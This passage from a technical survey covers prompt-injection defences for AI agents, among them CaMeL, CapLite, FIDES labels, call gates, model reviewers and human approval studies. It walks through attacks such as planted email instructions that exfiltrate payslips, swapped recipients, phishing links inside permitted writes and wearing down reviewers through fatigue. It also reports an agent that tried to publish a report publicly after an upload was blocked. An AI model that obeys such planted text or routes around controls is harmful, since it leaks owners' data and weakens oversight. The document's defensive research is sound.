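A planted instruction can distort the summary, but it can't start a mailbox search, because the model that calls tools never reads the email. The one exception to this separation is when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the model that calls tools.

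Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single bug that passes raw text to the privileged model removes the protection. The displayed summary could also trick the owner into pasting private data into a website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Instructions planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

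### CaMeL

DeepMind's system, CaMeL (2025), controls the arguments as well as the steps. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted version of Python, using only the user's request. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever a step needs information from untrusted text.

The interpreter tracks which values each new value came from. It also tags values with their source and who may read them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities gave permission to use a file.

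Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. In Willison's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. Because the address came from an email, the interpreter sends the reminder automatically only if the policy already lists that address as trusted. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

In the payslip attack, the owner asks only for a summary. A correct program for that request contains no payslip search and no send call, and the attacker's email cannot add them because the system reads it only after the program is fixed. This protection holds however often the quarantined model obeys planted text, provided the interpreter, the tags and the policy are correct.

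### CapLite

CaMeL also needs a model that can write a working program. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. With one model, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68% of episodes.

The proposed alternative, CapLite, requires only a list of tool calls. The planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then lists up to ten calls, with placeholders for values that are not yet available. CapLite commits to the write calls on this list before it reads any tool result. A separate component then looks up information and can adapt its searches to what it finds, but it cannot make write calls.

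Ordinary code runs the committed writes in order and stops at the first refusal, confirmation request or error. The writes that run are therefore always the first ones on the committed list, with nothing added or reordered.

The code also checks every argument that decides whom or what a write affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a file's identifier. Each must exactly match a value in the user's request. If an address appears only in an email, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. It applies the same check to web addresses in read calls.

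Suppose the owner asks the mail assistant to send a flight number to a partner and gives the partner's address. CapLite commits one message to that address. Planted text cannot add another message or change the recipient. But CapLite does not restrict the searches or the wording of the message, so planted text can influence both, and the partner could receive the owner's payslip figures along with the flight number.

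### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control, a much older method in computer security, attaches labels to data and tracks them as a program uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and gives it a secrecy label, which can list the people allowed to read it.

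If the agent derives z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

trusted(z) = trusted(x) AND trusted(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and only someone who may read every input may read the result. FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything in the model's context, because it cannot tell precisely which passages influenced the output.

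Software checks two rules before a call runs:

- **Trust:** an action with consequences may proceed only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. The policy can require trusted arguments too.
- **Secrecy:** the agent may send data only to people on its list of readers.

In the strictest version, the software refuses a write if its inputs are too untrusted for the action or too secret for the destination.

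### The mail assistant, label by label

The payslip attack shows how the labels combine. Suppose the software labels the text of every email as untrusted and readable only by its sender and recipients. The owner has asked for a summary, and at first the planner reads everything directly.

| Event | Label of the data at its source | Label of the planner's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The owner makes the request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
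| The assistant reads the attacker's email | Untrusted; owner and attacker | Untrusted; owner and attacker |
| The assistant finds the payslips | Untrusted; owner and payroll office | Untrusted; owner only |
| The planner proposes sending the figures to the attacker | Taken from the context | The software refuses the call |

The search runs because it changes nothing outside the agent. The send call fails the trust rule because the context is untrusted, and it fails the secrecy rule because the attacker is not permitted to read the data.

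The same labels can block legitimate work. If the owner asks the assistant to send a flight number to a partner, the planner has to get the number from the airline's email. Once it reads that email, its context is untrusted and only the owner and the airline may read the contents, so the message to the partner fails both rules.

FIDES solves the trust problem with the two-model pattern. It stores the airline's email in a variable, and a quarantined model extracts the flight number into a second variable. The planner puts the second variable's name into the send call without reading its contents. The decision to send and the partner's address came from the owner, so the call passes the trust rule if the policy allows untrusted text in the message body.

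The secrecy rule still blocks the call, because the partner was not a recipient of the airline's email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser policy in which a tool that sends data has to satisfy only one of the two rules. This allows the agent to send the flight number, on the assumption that a decision based only on trusted data reflects what the owner wants.

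Under the looser policy, planted text could make the assistant send the attacker an unrequested reply, because the attacker is still on the list of readers when the assistant has read only the attacker's email. That reply would reveal nothing from the rest of the mailbox, and the software would still refuse to send the payslips.

### What the designs cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark using GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had wrongly scored as successful attacks.

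The checks reduced the number of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Label checks alone stopped the attacks. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, except in travel, where the policy already allowed many of the tools and GPT-4o struggled to use variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

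The zero is partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. No such list of attacks exists for a real mailbox, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that a developer would get them right.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like this one understate the benefit of labels. Many ordinary agents ask a person to approve every consequential call, but benchmarks usually ignore these approvals when scoring tasks. Using o3-mini without human help, an ordinary agent that needed such approvals completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

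PRUDENTIA, a version that shows the planner the labels and rules so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1%. These figures matter to an owner who would otherwise approve each action, but someone who already lets an agent act without approval would see only the loss in completed tasks.

CaMeL's original results were better. It solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. A drop of seven percentage points would be a low price for strong protection, but later tests with other models and tasks found much larger losses. Xu and colleagues ran these systems on AgentDojo with their 15 open-weight models:

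| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL was nearly as secure as CapLite, and 17 of CaMeL's 20 failures occurred with one small model. CapLite's main advantage was using less than a fifth as many tokens. With Gemma 4 12B, which usually wrote valid programs, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack and CapLite completed 42.0%. A developer with a capable model may therefore do better with CaMeL.

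CapLite failed tasks mostly because it planned poorly. In 43% of its failures without an attack, the committed list had missing or wrong writes. Requests for confirmation, which the test counted as failures, accounted for only about 8% to 12% of failures.

Xu and colleagues tested which parts of CapLite mattered by removing them one at a time and running 7,432 attacks on eight of the models. When the planner could add writes after reading tool results, 53 attacks succeeded. When they removed the final check on calls and argument values, 106 succeeded. Fixing the plan early and strictly checking arguments therefore protect against different attacks.

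CaMeL did worse still on the newer benchmark in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), whose attacks tamper with the user's task. It let through only 1% to 2% of attacks but completed 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack. The testers had to write CaMeL's policies and trust labels themselves, so the result reflects their choices as well as CaMeL's design.

Some evidence suggests that these designs also resist attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites its attacks in response to the defence it is testing. CaMeL and ROPE, another system that restricts where arguments may come from, resisted these attacks best. Rewording an attack helps much less when the defence checks where a value came from, regardless of how persuasive the text is.

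### Tasks whose next step depends on what is read

A fixed plan works well for a request such as "summarize my new mail", because the steps are the same whatever the messages contain. It works badly when the steps depend on the messages. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user whose manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and some requests about an event. The user asks the agent to take care of everything requested in the email. No planner can list the necessary calls without learning what is in the email.

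By Costa and colleagues' count, such tasks made up about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of its office tasks. FIDES often failed the banking ones because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule prevents. *AgentDyn* (2026) presents a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks that all require the agent to plan as it works, and reports severe losses for CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan.

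A CaMeL program can handle some variation through loops and branches, but the model has to anticipate every branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost any window or error could appear. The average plan grew to about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

The planner can also learn a little about untrusted text without reading it. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details directly into the calendar call. An attacker can still create a false meeting, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to do something else.

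*Trident* extends this idea by limiting how many bits the planner may learn. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and other restricted answers count for more. The system also counts signals that an attacker could trigger, such as a failed query. If the budget is β bits for answers and σ bits for these signals, planted text can select among at most 2^(β+σ) observable courses of action. A budget of three yes-or-no answers and no other signals allows at most eight.

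One of the eight courses of action could still be harmful, so *Trident* also restricts each tool call. In the catering example, a rule written in advance permits one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier in the company's records. The account number comes from those records, so the email can't redirect the payment. The amount may still come from the email, so an attacker could inflate it up to the limit.

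Under attack, *Trident* completed between 54% and 74% of 45 tasks written by its designers, depending on the model. On average, it completed more tasks than the other defences they tested, including CaMeL and FIDES. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls that *Trident* referred for approval.

Some requests are too open-ended for any of these designs. If the user says only "Do what Jane's email says", the request gives the agent no way to tell what Jane wants from what an attacker has added to the email. The agent then has to ask the user or refuse.

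### Planted values inside permitted arguments

Even when the steps are fixed, some arguments have to come from untrusted text. The mail assistant cannot send a useful summary without using what strangers wrote. Costa and colleagues note that a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the planner would send without detecting the problem. Requiring a trusted message body would prevent this, but it would also block any summary of untrusted mail.

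*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* tested a monitor that limits each task to the tool calls it needs, using a simulated model that always obeys the attacker. Attacks still succeeded in 23.1% of episodes, with an average harm of 0.69 out of 10. These attacks put false or harmful content in permitted writes, such as a phishing link in an email the agent was allowed to send.

That harm score probably understates the risk for the mail assistant. The researchers rated harm by the type of tool and ignored the content, so a false report always scored 3. A phishing link in a message from the owner's account could cost a friend a lot of money.

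Attackers can also exploit how users refer to things. A user may ask an agent to update a file and give only its name, while the tool needs an identifier that the agent must search for. An attacker could create another file with the same name. Xu and colleagues considered letting CapLite accept the identifier of any record that matched the user's description, but attacks using planted records then succeeded in 23 of 103 tests. They kept the stricter rule, under which no such attack succeeded in 104 tests, although it requires asking the user for confirmation more often.

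### Labels that spread until everything is blocked

Labels combine in only one direction, so an agent's context becomes more restricted as it reads, which security researchers call label creep. For example, an assistant that works through a morning's mail in a single context soon has text that is untrusted and that only the owner may read.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the problem in teams of agents that pass information to each other. They generated thousands of artificial tasks, marked some tool calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer intermediaries picked up the label. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of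 their number.

Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents also reduced the spread of labels. No arrangement prevented it completely, even when agents had exactly the connections a task needed. The simulation used no language models, and the policy would not always refuse a call with a sensitive label. The results are therefore better evidence of how labels spread than of how many real tasks would fail.

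A developer can slow the spread of labels by attaching them to smaller pieces of data, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that this is difficult inside a model, because its context can mix information from many sources. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies the messages that influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone, so that the new answer needs only their labels.

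Labels can also miss information. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choices. If the agent replies to a stranger only when the owner is on holiday, the reply reveals the owner's absence even if its text contains no private data.

Girrens and Wang's system covers this case by labelling decisions. It checks a complete plan before running it, and every step inside a loop also takes the label of the data that controls the loop. This works because a written plan has a point where the loop ends. *Trident* notes that an agent that keeps replanning has no such point, so every later action would inherit the labels of everything the agent had learned.

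PACE (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies less on labels alone. Before each call, it traces a graph of where the arguments came from and checks whether untrusted or private data could reach a harmful effect. Since that possibility does not prove an attack, PACE separately checks whether the user's request authorizes the effect. A call that uses untrusted text can therefore run if the user asked for it.

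The researchers compared PACE with other defences on eight benchmarks. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. Agents using PACE had task completion rates at most three percentage points lower than undefended agents. When the researchers tested its components separately, they found that most of the security came from checking effects against the request.

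PACE's strongest guarantee does not cover the version that produced these results. The guarantee requires the final call to keep untrusted and private data away from harmful effects, but the tested version could restore a call that the graph check had blocked if the call had passed the check against the user's request. The results are good evidence for the check against the user's request, but weaker evidence that tracing data adds much to it.

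### Rules that somebody has to write

If labels could only become stricter, the mail assistant could never send the flight number under the strict policy. Information-flow control therefore allows two kinds of exception, declassification and endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines declassification as the permitted release of specified sensitive information. Endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

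It is hard to decide when to allow these exceptions. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that a release rule can specify what the agent may release, who may approve it, and where and when the release may happen. Each of its own exceptions works only once, for an exact piece of content and an exact destination. An owner could approve sending the flight number to the partner this way without approving the rest of the airline's email. The system can't control what the partner does with the number afterwards.

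PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse a whole message. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the planner then treats the email as trusted, so a user who overlooks a planted eleventh task endorses it too. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar shortcut for declassification, because whether private information should be released depends heavily on the situation.

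CaMeL's designers acknowledged that users have to write and maintain security policies, and that frequent approval requests can tire them. This worried Willison, who has trouble with such policies himself despite two decades of work on application security. Labelling data automatically does not remove the problem. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, but noted that someone may have shared it more widely.

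CapLite avoids handwritten policies by classifying tools by their names and descriptions. A tool that starts with "get" or "search" is normally a read, one that starts with "send" or "delete" is a write, and CapLite refuses any tool it can't classify. Its classifications matched separately prepared labels for all 74 AgentDojo tools, but the method works only if the descriptions are accurate.

Descriptions of real tools can leave out important effects. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as writing a file but also sends the file's size to a usage-data service. Defences that track data need someone to specify such effects by hand for each outside tool. This is laborious, and the specification can become wrong when the supplier changes the code.

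## Checking each call before it runs

A gate examines each fully formed tool call before it runs and allows or denies it, regardless of what text led the planner to propose it. This is a narrower job than labeling data, since labels have to follow the data all the way through an agent and fail when a tool does something its description leaves out.

### What a gate compares

When the mail assistant's planner proposes a message, the gate receives the tool's name and all its arguments, which are the recipient, subject and body. It may also receive the user's request and the identity of the agent making the call. The gate compares these with rules that the planner cannot change, then allows the call, denies it or refers it to a reviewer. For example, a rule that permits only recipients the user named would stop the payslip attack.

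The gate must be able to stop the call before the tool runs. Bouras and colleagues, who built CapScope, a gate for coding agents, note that software that only observes tool calls is not enough.

The check must also cover every route to a forbidden effect, which security engineers call complete mediation. Zheng and Yang advise developers to test which effects an agent can cause, because a list of registered tools may leave out routes such as a second name for a tool or a recovery procedure. When they left one side route open in their own prototype, the forbidden effect occurred even though every check on the main route still worked.

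An agent can find such a route without any attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies a permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated reviewer stopped the attempt, which a gate on the internal drive alone would have missed.

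### From a list of tools to permissions for one task

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* compares four gates of increasing strictness on 13 tasks with 12 simulated tools. The researchers first tested each gate against 33 variants of forbidden calls, some of which disguised a forbidden value as a permitted one, and counted how many it would let through. They then ran the tasks with two small open models as planners, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attack episodes for each combination of gate and model.

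| Gate | What it checks | Variants admitted, out of 33 | Attacks executed, 1.5B model | Attacks executed, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Not applicable | 66% | 86% |
| Tool list | The name of the tool | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | The arguments as well | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, with protection against disguised values | 6 | 9% | 22% |
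| Task permissions | Whether this task needs this exact kind of call, and whether it sends out confidential data | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

As in Alhindi's tests, a tool list gives no protection once the task needs the tool that the attacker wants to use. An argument check can limit the recipients, but only if it interprets an address the same way the mail service does. The same problem arises with files and commands, so CapScope works out which file a path leads to before comparing it with the permitted folders, and splits compound commands to check each part.

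Permissions set for a single task are stricter. They can allow a message to the partner and nothing else, even if the owner often writes to other people. With a gate enforcing these permissions, the two models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the gate allowed it in only 1.3% and 7.7%.

The simple and hardened argument checks did about equally well in these episodes because the planted texts were fixed and the models did not try different ways of writing an argument. The researchers also simulated an attacker who had 25 attempts and varied the arguments. That attacker eventually got past the simple checks in 84.6% of campaigns and the hardened ones in 30.8%. A developer who tested only with fixed attacks would have no reason to prefer the hardened checks.

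The experiment's design partly accounts for the results for task permissions. The gate's list of permitted calls was the same list the researchers used to decide whether an attack had succeeded, and a real developer has no such list to copy. When the researchers simulated a planner that always obeyed the attacker, and they left out each rule with a 20% probability, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on their 10-point scale.

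The gate rarely kept the models from finishing their tasks. Without an attack, the 7B model finished 99% of its tasks with or without task permissions. The 1.5B model improved from 50% without them to 71% with them, because the gate blocked unauthorized calls that the model was making by mistake.

### Deriving permissions from the request

Someone or something has to turn the user's request into permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, start from an account's standing permissions, which cover everything the agent might ever need, and narrow them for each request:

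P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

Here u is the user's request, a is the application, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". If the user asks to see recent records, the system hides the export tool from the planner and refuses any export call the planner still makes. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the system rejects a call with 2,350. A request to find duplicates and delete the one the user approves needs two permissions, and the system issues the second only after the user has picked a record.

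The formula guarantees that a request can never add to the standing permissions, but whether the narrowed permissions match what the user meant depends on software interpreting the request correctly. In Zhu and Wang's end-to-end trials with real models, no unsafe action ran to completion, but the system still accepted unsafe authority at rates of 9% to 27%, in drafts that it did not execute. Interpreting requests more strictly removed these drafts but made the agent much less useful.

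CapScope makes a separate model call to predict which files and commands a task will need. That model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but none of their contents. Ordinary code then validates the prediction and freezes it before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Each permission has a type of effect (read, write or execute) and a test of the arguments. A call runs only if the agent has a permission whose effect type matches the call and whose test the call's arguments pass.

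Each agent has its own permissions, and an agent that delegates work can pass on only those within the limit for the whole task. Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five repair tasks. The planted effect occurred in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under three less restrictive arrangements. CapScope completed 68 of the 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 for the others.

Permissions of this kind are awkward when the agent has to look something up to find the right value. *APEX* (2026) describes a gate that fixes where a value may come from but not the value itself. For example, a contract written from the user's request could direct a payment to the supplier with the lowest price in a given table. Before the payment runs, software uses its records of earlier tool calls to work out which supplier that is, and refuses the payment if the agent has proposed a different one.

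APEX also places unique markers in outside text, at points where no legitimate step would carry them into a call. A call that contains a marker must therefore have used information the task did not endorse. The contract check and the markers catch different attacks. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 57.6% of the time without the contract check, close to the 59.8% for an undefended agent, while removing the markers made no difference. On another, removing the markers raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6.45%.

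With both checks on, *APEX* reports no successful attacks on five of six benchmarks and an attack success rate of 0.56% on the sixth. Adaptive attacks also failed on the parts of three benchmarks where the researchers could apply them. In AgentDojo runs without attacks, the agent completed 86.6% of tasks with the defence and 88.7% without it. These are strong results for a gate that needs no handwritten policy for each task. But a model writes the contract and sometimes chooses among several acceptable values, so it can still grant the wrong permissions if it misreads the request. The contract also cannot express a request to carry out whatever an email asks for.

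### Harm inside permitted calls

In the experiment with the two Qwen models, every attack that got past the task permissions occurred in the same task, which required the agent to write a status report. The planted text made the report false, but the gate allowed the calls because they used the tool and file the user wanted.

The 7.7% figure for the larger model is 12 episodes out of 156, and those 12 are all the attack episodes for that one task. The figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If half the tasks had involved writing reports, the same gate might have admitted half the attacks. More argument checks would not help, because nothing in the arguments distinguishes a false report from a true one.

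*APEX* also does not guarantee protection against this kind of harm. In its example, a user authorizes a reply based on an email thread, and the attacker controls only the reply's content. The researchers attribute this gap to the user's own authorization and conclude that closing it would take a content rule written for that particular task.

An attacker can also steal data using only permitted calls. CapScope is not designed to keep data confidential, and Bouras and colleagues state that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data. For example, a gate that checks only the recipient would let the mail assistant send the payslips to an approved partner. Blocking that email also requires data labels.

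### When the approved call changes on the way

A gate cannot prevent harm if other software alters the call after approval, like the adapter in Zheng and Yang's payment example that replaces a merchant's short name with the attacker's account number. Their design, Continuity, requires proof of every security-relevant change between approval and effect:

1. A trusted authority signs a statement of what the task permits.
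2. Each component signs the version of the call it passes on, and may change only the fields assigned to it.
3. When the adapter replaces a short name with an account number, a trusted directory must have signed a record that links the two. A separate verifier compares this record with the call before and after the change.
4. The verifier issues a single-use permit for the exact final call.
5. Just before the payment, the software that commits it checks the permit again, including whether anyone has revoked it.

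A compromised adapter can sign its own output but can't forge the directory's record, so the verifier rejects the attacker's account number.

To test the design, Zheng and Yang created 32 types of fault in four settings: email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents. Twenty variations of each gave 2,560 attack instances. The full design allowed no harmful effects, completed all 700 ordinary tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for review. Its checks typically took about 7 milliseconds in total.

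The less complete designs did far worse. A list of permitted tools allowed a harmful effect in every instance. The strongest of these designs, which combined a policy check with a permit for the final call, allowed one in 65.6% of instances. That design issued the permit after the adapter had acted, so when the adapter substituted the attacker's account, the permit was valid for that account.

The 65.6% is the share of combinations of fault and setting, 84 of 128, against which the strongest incomplete design had no protection. It does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because Zheng and Yang used no language model and chose the faults themselves, and the 20 variations of each fault behaved alike. The test does show which gap each omission leaves. For example, leaving alternative routes unguarded exposed 24 combinations that the full design had covered. The full design also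 relies on the directory being correct, because it would accept a correctly signed record with the wrong account number.

### Models as reviewers

Precise rules are easier to write for payments than for a coding agent, which may run thousands of different commands. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a second model judge the calls that fixed rules do not settle.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI checks the actions of its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where they needed no approval. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7. In synthetic tests, it denied 99.3% of injected attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included deletions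 and tampering, although the team considered many of the missed cases too minor to block. OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the team does not expect this kind of system to provide guarantees.

A reviewer that reads the same hostile text as the planner may be misled by it too. The reviewer described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs, where planted text usually arrives. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, since a misled agent's explanation could make a bad call look justified. This reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

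It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than the arithmetic suggests. If two reviewers fail independently, the chance that both miss a forbidden action is the product of their separate miss rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this with 560 actions that a gate should block. The reviewers were four language models and a set of 174 text-matching rules. With a referral to a human counted as a catch, two of the comparisons came out as follows:

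| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

P_joint is the share of actions that both reviewers missed, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For two independent reviewers, n is 2. For the two judges in the table, n is 1.32, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, n is 2.06.

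Yang added a judge from a different company, DeepSeek, but its misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as theirs overlapped with each other. A reviewer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it would add to the others. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

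The case for combining rules with a judge is good but limited. Yang found no detectable correlation between their errors, but this doesn't prove that the errors are independent. The rules missed 52.9% of unfamiliar actions, which mostly involved cloud services. Every reviewer missed most of the risky commands in a set from another research team. Yang also didn't test the reviewers against an attacker who adapted to them. Someone who knew the rules could write a forbidden call that matched none of them, leaving only the judge to stop it.

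### People as reviewers

Many agents ask the user before they act. Anthropic initially reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. Most commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to object to some kinds of request.

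A better test is to include a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research company give coding work to 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

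The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, and Anthropic used the results to justify making automated review the default. Even so, weak motivation alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, which also fits what users do elsewhere. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which largely removes the check because a Python program can do almost anything.

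People did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

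The group that wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that was asked to approve each action, even though the rules were meant to strengthen control. Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed most decisions. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

Requiring approval for each action therefore stopped roughly 60% of the excessive ones in Yan's study, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's. The tasks were very different, and bad requests were much more common in Yan's study, where more than a third of the actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones. A mailbox owner's situation would be closer to theirs, since attacks are rare.

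Approval prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt may show the command that starts a script but not what the script will do to the user's files. For the mail assistant, a useful prompt would show the actual recipient and the full message.

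An attacker can exploit fatigue by making the planner send one request after another. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulated this, with no human participants. The simulated reviewer catches a forbidden call with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k

where L is the average number of legitimate requests per task and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests. With L = 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of forbidden calls at first and 36% after ten earlier requests.

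The researchers paired this reviewer with a planner that always obeyed the attacker, and used no other gate. They then limited how many requests could reach the reviewer in one episode, and software denied the rest. The last column gives the results without an attack.

| Requests allowed per episode | Simulated attacks that led to a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
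| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

Even when the researchers removed every effect of tiredness and repetition, 92.6% of attacks still led to a severe action, because a planner with unlimited attempts only needs the reviewer to make one mistake. Limiting the number of requests therefore helps, though a hostile planner could use up the limit and block requests the owner wanted to approve. The simulation assumes that a fresh human reviewer catches 90% of forbidden calls, far more than Anthropic's testers caught even early in a session.

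The simulated reviewer was more useful behind the gate with task permissions. Asking the reviewer to approve the most severe actions changed nothing there, because the gate had already blocked all the forbidden ones. But when the reviewer also checked permitted writes after the agent had read outside text, average harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26. In the mail assistant, software would fix the recipient, and the owner would read the message before it goes out.

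## Telling a control that held from an attack that failed for another reason

Suppose the mail assistant's developer installs a gate that allows mail only to recipients the user named. To test it, the developer plants an instruction in an email, asks the assistant for a summary, and finds that no payslips have left the mailbox. The gate may have stopped them. But if the planner ignored the planted text, it never proposed the forbidden message, and the result would have been the same without the gate.

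### Six ways an attack can fail

A test can end without the prohibited effect for at least six reasons, and the developer needs a different record to establish each one.

| Why no payslips left | Record that establishes it |
|---|---|
| The planted text never reached the planner | The complete input to the model, with the planted text absent |
| The planner ignored the text | The complete input with the text present, and output with no forbidden call, from a planner that can make such a call when asked |
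| The planner tried but produced an unusable call | The planner's raw output, including calls that the program could not read or run |
| The tool was missing or broken | The list of tools on offer, the tool's error message, and a permitted call that fails in the same way |
| A different control blocked the call | A denial that names the other control |
| The gate blocked the call | The gate's denial of that exact call, an unchanged outside system, and a run without the gate in which the same call has its effect |

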